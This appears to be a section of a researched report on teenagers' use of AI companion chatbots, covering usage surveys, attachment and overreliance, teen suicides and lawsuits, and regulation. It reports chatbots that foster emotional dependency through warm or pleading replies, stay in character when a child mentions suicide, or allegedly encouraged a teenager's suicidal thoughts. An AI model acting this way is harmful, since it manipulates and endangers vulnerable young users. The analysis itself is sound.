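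The alliance between client and therapist accounts for about 3% of the variation in outcome among young clients, compared with 8% among adults. Other reviews found similar results for young people. *Meta-analysis of the prospective relation between alliance and outcome* found a correlation of 0.19 between alliance and outcome in 28 studies of 2,419 young people, and *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* found a correlation of 0.18.

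*Therapeutic alliance during trauma focused treatment in adolescent and young adult patients* suggests why the alliance is harder to build with this age group. The therapist, patient and caregiver may want different things. A teenager sent to treatment by adults may see no need for it, and may also want independence from adults, including the therapist.

A companion avoids these difficulties because the girl can open the app without anyone sending her, and it doesn't have to satisfy her father. But no parent has an alliance with it either. Her father's trust in the therapist helps because he drives her to sessions and can change how he behaves at home. He may not know about the app. According to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026), 63% of the 12- to 21-year-olds who use chatbots for mental health advice have told nobody.

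Ruptures also matter in therapy with adolescents. In *When adolescents stop psychological therapy*, O'Keeffe, Martin and Midgley (2020) studied 35 teenagers treated for depression, of whom 14 finished and 21 dropped out. They interviewed the dropouts and their therapists afterwards, and classed 14 of the dropouts as dissatisfied and seven as having got what they needed. Session recordings showed that those seven had similar alliances and ruptures to the teenagers who finished. The dissatisfied group had weaker alliances and more ruptures, which often went unrepaired.

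Therapists contributed to these ruptures by responding minimally, persisting with an activity, or focusing on risk. The last is awkward for designers of chatbots for teenagers, because regulators and parents most want those chatbots to focus on risk. The sample is too small to show that ruptures caused the dropout, and only about half a dozen studies have examined rupture and repair in adolescents.

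### How many teenagers use companions

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The 72% figure is the best known, but other surveys report very different numbers, depending on what they count.

| Survey | Ages | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
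| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| | | Used one for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Use chatbots | 64% |
| | | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| | | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Ever used a chatbot | 67% |
| | | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
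| National study, 2026 | 12–21 | Used a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | 9–17 | Used AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | Over half |

The Pew figures are from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 teenagers. The March 2026 figures are from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which reports that 37% of children who use AI, or about 32% of all children, have discussed their feelings with it.

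The first and third rows can't both be right if they measure the same thing, because more teenagers had used a companion in the spring than used any chatbot in the autumn. The first survey's definition of a companion probably explains the difference. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes it as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The survey told teenagers that this included role-play with characters from games or shows, and ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion. A boy who role-plays with a cartoon villain for ten minutes is a companion user in that survey, but in Pew's he would more likely be among the 47% who use chatbots for fun. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may also have confused companions with the models that power them, such as ChatGPT, although the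 question defined the term.

In both 2025 surveys of teenagers, 12% reported using AI for emotional support. The share has probably risen since. HealthDay reports that the figure for 12- to 21-year-olds rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. The survey that found 13.1% covered 1,058 people, according to *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* in Psychiatric News.

The Jed Foundation's figure is the highest partly because of its wording. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 17-year-old who has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she is overwhelmed. She could truthfully say that she uses AI when overwhelmed, although the help she gets is practical. The foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, also drew its 5,500 students from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in its own programme (*JED Releases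 Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so they don't represent the whole country.

British children, too, are more likely to use chatbots than to feel close to them. In a 2025 survey by the charity Internet Matters, 64% of children aged 9 to 17 used chatbots, and 35% of those users said that talking to one was like talking to a friend.

Regular emotional use is much rarer than occasional use. In the March 2026 survey, 13% of children who use AI discussed their feelings with it at least weekly, or about 11% of all children. When asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. The share choosing a chatbot was 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or below out of 10.

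### Warm and plainly artificial chatbots

In an experiment reported in *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, two chatbot conversations about the same everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot used a *relational* style, speaking in the first person with warmth and promises of commitment. In the other, it used a *transparent* style, saying that it wasn't human and keeping to information. If a fifteen-year-old wrote that her friends had left her out of a group chat, a relational reply might begin, "I'm so sorry, I'm always on your side." A transparent one might begin, "I'm an AI, so I haven't been through this, but here are two things you could try."

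The adolescents preferred the relational chatbot more often than the transparent one. They rated it as more human-like, likable, trustworthy and emotionally close, but found the two about equally helpful. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent style. Similarly, adults in the British steering trials never rated the warmer versions of a chatbot as more helpful.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. The young people most drawn to a warm chatbot may therefore be those with the fewest alternatives. Having few alternatives could make the chatbot valuable to them or make them more likely to become dependent on it, and the experiment can't show which. The participants also read conversations rather than having them,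 and a lonely child might mind a style that seems cold on the page more, or less, after a month of using it.

### Teenagers who say they rely on a companion too much

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) compared teenagers' posts about their own overuse with six components that psychologists use to describe behavioural addictions such as gambling. The examples below are hypothetical and involve the fifteen-year-old and a character on a companion app.

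| Component | What she might do | Also common in a healthy attachment? |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Think about the character all through maths | Sometimes |
| Mood modification | Open the app to calm down after a row | Yes, as a safe haven |
| Tolerance | Need three hours for the comfort one hour used to bring | No |
| Withdrawal | Feel miserable when her phone is confiscated | Yes, as separation distress |
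| Conflict | Skip a friend's birthday to keep chatting | No |
| Relapse | Delete the app on Sunday and reinstall it on Tuesday | No |

The last column shows that ordinary attachment can meet some of these conditions. A girl who takes her troubles to her grandmother and misses her badly in the holidays would meet two of the six. Tolerance and conflict are better evidence of a problem because they match the two signs of dependence used earlier: the benefit has faded, or the relationship is crowding out other people. Relapse also indicates that the adolescent wanted to stop. The paper also found that intense attachment and simulated intimacy set these accounts apart from overuse of games or social media, so a checklist developed for gambling may miss part of what is happening.

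*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* uses a larger dataset, including 9,172 quotations from the main Character.AI forum on Reddit, 2,635 from the ChatGPT forum and 1,057 from the main Replika forum. Much of what researchers know about teenage overreliance therefore comes from role-play with characters, although ChatGPT is the chatbot most teenagers use. Such posts are evidence that the problem exists and describe what it feels like, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because teenagers with no complaint have little reason to write them.

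### Surveys that link use with loneliness and distress

Children who use AI more often are lonelier on average. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used it less often or never. Happiness differed less, at 7.9 out of 10 for daily users and 8.5 for children who never used AI.

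These figures cover AI of every kind, including search summaries and homework help, so they are weak evidence about companionship. More relevantly, 45% of the lonelier AI users in the survey had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of the others. Common Sense Media cautions that this difference doesn't establish cause and effect.

The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI when in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more often had a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. These results received more attention because they concern suicide. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) announced them in October, and *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026) discussed them for teachers.

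Some of this association comes from the question itself, since a student who is seldom distressed has few chances to use AI when distressed. A student's suicidal thoughts may also predate their first use of a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributes to distress or distressed students turn to AI. The finding is still useful to schools because students who confide in chatbots are more likely than others to need help, whatever the cause.

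Researchers need to follow the same children over time to separate these explanations. The psychologist Anne Maheux and her colleagues at the University of North Carolina have studied middle-school pupils in one state. She told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their difficulties worse. Folk and Dunn found a similar pattern for emotional isolation in adults. Maheux's study had not been published when she described it, and neither study could rule out that some other factor explained the link.

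### Benefits for young people

The strongest argument for letting teenagers use chatbots is that some have nobody else to talk to. The Jed Foundation and the company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, and 12% had used AI for their mental health. Of these, 65% said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely as others to have used AI this way.

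*Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, which covers the same survey, reports that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to a good experience over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was one support among several. Young people who can't get care may also have more serious problems, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the chatbot.

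Practice may be another benefit. In the March survey, 40% of children who use AI had practised conversations or social skills with it, as had 47% of those who find it hard to make friends. The fifteen-year-old could rehearse what to say on her first morning back at school, much as the widow rehearsed her phone call. Dunn's experiment suggests that rehearsal makes people more likely to have the conversation, but this is untested in shy fifteen-year-olds.

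Teenagers are also less enthusiastic about chatbots than their usage suggests. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of teenagers have used one in their free time, but only 11% of those users enjoy it "a lot". When asked which platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT. These figures suggest that most young people are not strongly attached to chatbots, though a small group may be.

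Several claims often made about teenagers rest on studies of adults:

- that a conversation with a companion relieves loneliness for the moment;
- that a warmer chatbot produces more attachment within a month;
- that pleading or teasing replies keep people from logging off;
- that giving up AI for two weeks makes people slightly less lonely.

The benefits and harms of AI companions could be greater or smaller for adolescents than for adults. De Freitas expects teenagers to be especially vulnerable to a companion whose replies sound hurt when they leave, because he thinks their social sensitivity develops ahead of their impulse control. This prediction is reasonable, but the experiment on such replies recruited only adults.

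### When a teenager is in danger

Chatbots often fail to point a troubled child towards help. Of the children in the March survey who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said that a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support, as did 48% of those who were often or sometimes lonely. Chatbots didn't fail all of the other 61%, because not every conversation about feelings calls for a referral.

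Tests with scripted users can show how chatbots respond when a user is in distress. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often answered inappropriately when a user described depression, anxiety or thoughts of self-harm. Those audits weren't specific to teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's teenage version and found mixed results.

Among children who use chatbots, 17% had seen or read something from a chatbot that they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of these children told a trusted adult. In response to a broader question in the 2025 survey, 34% of teenage users of companions said they had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

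A referral is also only a first step. O'Keeffe and colleagues found that therapists sometimes contributed to ruptures by focusing on risk, even though they could hear the teenager's reaction and try to repair the damage. A chatbot that gives a helpline number and changes the subject could cause a similar rupture, so after giving the number it has to keep responding to what the teenager says.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

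In February 2024, a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot*, she alleged that the design encouraged emotional dependency and lacked adequate safeguards for vulnerable users. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle her case and several brought by other families.

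In April 2025, a sixteen-year-old boy in California died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. Other families have since sued, and Scientific American has reported that several AI companies face legal action over teenagers' use of their chatbots.

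A settlement doesn't establish whether a chatbot caused a death, and suicide seldom has a single cause. A few cases also can't show how often such harm occurs among millions of users. But a company can identify a safety problem without knowing its product's average effect. If a child says he wants to die and the chatbot stays in character, the conversation is enough to show that the product failed, whether or not it changed what he did.

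### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI first tried to make its product safer by introducing a version for teenagers that restricted romantic and mature conversations. Then, in October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by late November. Do and colleagues describe this change as having two stages, a limit of two hours a day and then removal.

For the teenagers involved, this was a forced ending, comparable to a clinic announcing that it will no longer treat anyone under 18. They had about four weeks' notice, far more than Soulmate's or Qwen's users got. The two-hour daily limit looks a little like the way therapists space out sessions before the last one, but two hours a day is still a lot of conversation, and a time limit alone doesn't show how teenagers are coping between conversations.

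For support, the company said that teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters, but they could no longer have the conversations that an attached user would miss. A therapist would also have offered a review and a referral.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that several users called the ban "absolute hell", but still describes the ban as a much-needed intervention. This evidence comes from a few posts, and the number of upset teenagers is unknown. Do and colleagues found that expressions of distress rose after disruptions in general, but their estimates pool many events and all ages, so they can't show how teenagers reacted to the ban.

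The ending was unusual because the loss was ambiguous and could be completely private. The characters still existed and adults could still talk to them, so a seventeen-year-old might wait until she turned eighteen. If the fifteen-year-old had never told her father about the character, she would have had to explain the relationship before he could comfort her about its ending.

### Exclude, restrict or withdraw with support

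Common Sense Media advises that nobody under 18 should use AI companions until the products have safeguards that eliminate "relational manipulation and emotional dependency risks", according to The Christian Post's *Advocate warns against teen use of AI companions* (2025). The case for exclusion is that companies should show a product to be safe before children use it, and that children lose little by waiting because no lasting benefit has been proven. China has excluded minors from one kind of companion, virtual partners.

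Whether exclusion helps depends on what the excluded teenagers turn to instead. The fifteen-year-old may be better off if she tells a friend what she used to tell the character, but little has changed if she tells ChatGPT. The second outcome looks at least as likely, since 69% of those in the Surgo survey who used AI for their mental health used tools that weren't designed for it. Age limits are also weak in practice. 36% of nine-year-olds have used chatbots whose usual minimum age is 13. Young people who turned to AI because they trusted nobody else lose the most from a ban.

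The second approach, taken by California's Senate Bill 243, lets minors keep using the chatbot but changes what it may do. Under the law, in force since January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. For users of all ages, operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referral to crisis services. New York's law requires a similar protocol and similar reminders for all users.

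Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence for also restricting how the chatbot talks. If adolescents find a plainly artificial chatbot just as helpful, a company could drop the declarations of loyalty without making it much less useful. A three-hour reminder seems weak by comparison, since it would reach the fifteen-year-old only after she had talked for most of an evening. But restriction depends on the company knowing who is a minor, and a teenager who finds the safe version dull may lie about her age or choose a less careful app. Companies' promises about design also need checking, as the tests of ChatGPT's teenage version showed.

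Supported withdrawal is a way of carrying out either policy. If a company has to end or restrict these relationships, it should do so with notice, access to saved conversations, a gradual reduction and help in finding a person to talk to. *"Death" of a Chatbot* argues that removing vulnerable users from a harmful platform can be right and still hurt them if nobody helps with the transition.

The main objection to a gradual ending is that it prolongs exposure to harm. A child whose companion encourages self-harm would remain in danger throughout a four-week notice period. A company can meet most of this objection by stopping sexual role-play and unsafe replies about suicide immediately, and phasing out ordinary conversation over a month.

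Finding her a person to talk to is harder. Youth therapists try to involve parents, but if the companion wrote to the fifteen-year-old's father, it would reveal a secret, and she might never confide in an app or an adult again. Unless she is in danger, the companion would do better to ask whom she would like to tell, perhaps an aunt or a teacher, and help her write the message.

A company about to exclude its under-18 users could test this without delaying the safety measure for anyone. It could end open-ended chat for all of them on the same date, offer a randomly chosen half help in contacting someone they trust, and ask both groups a month later whom they had talked to since.
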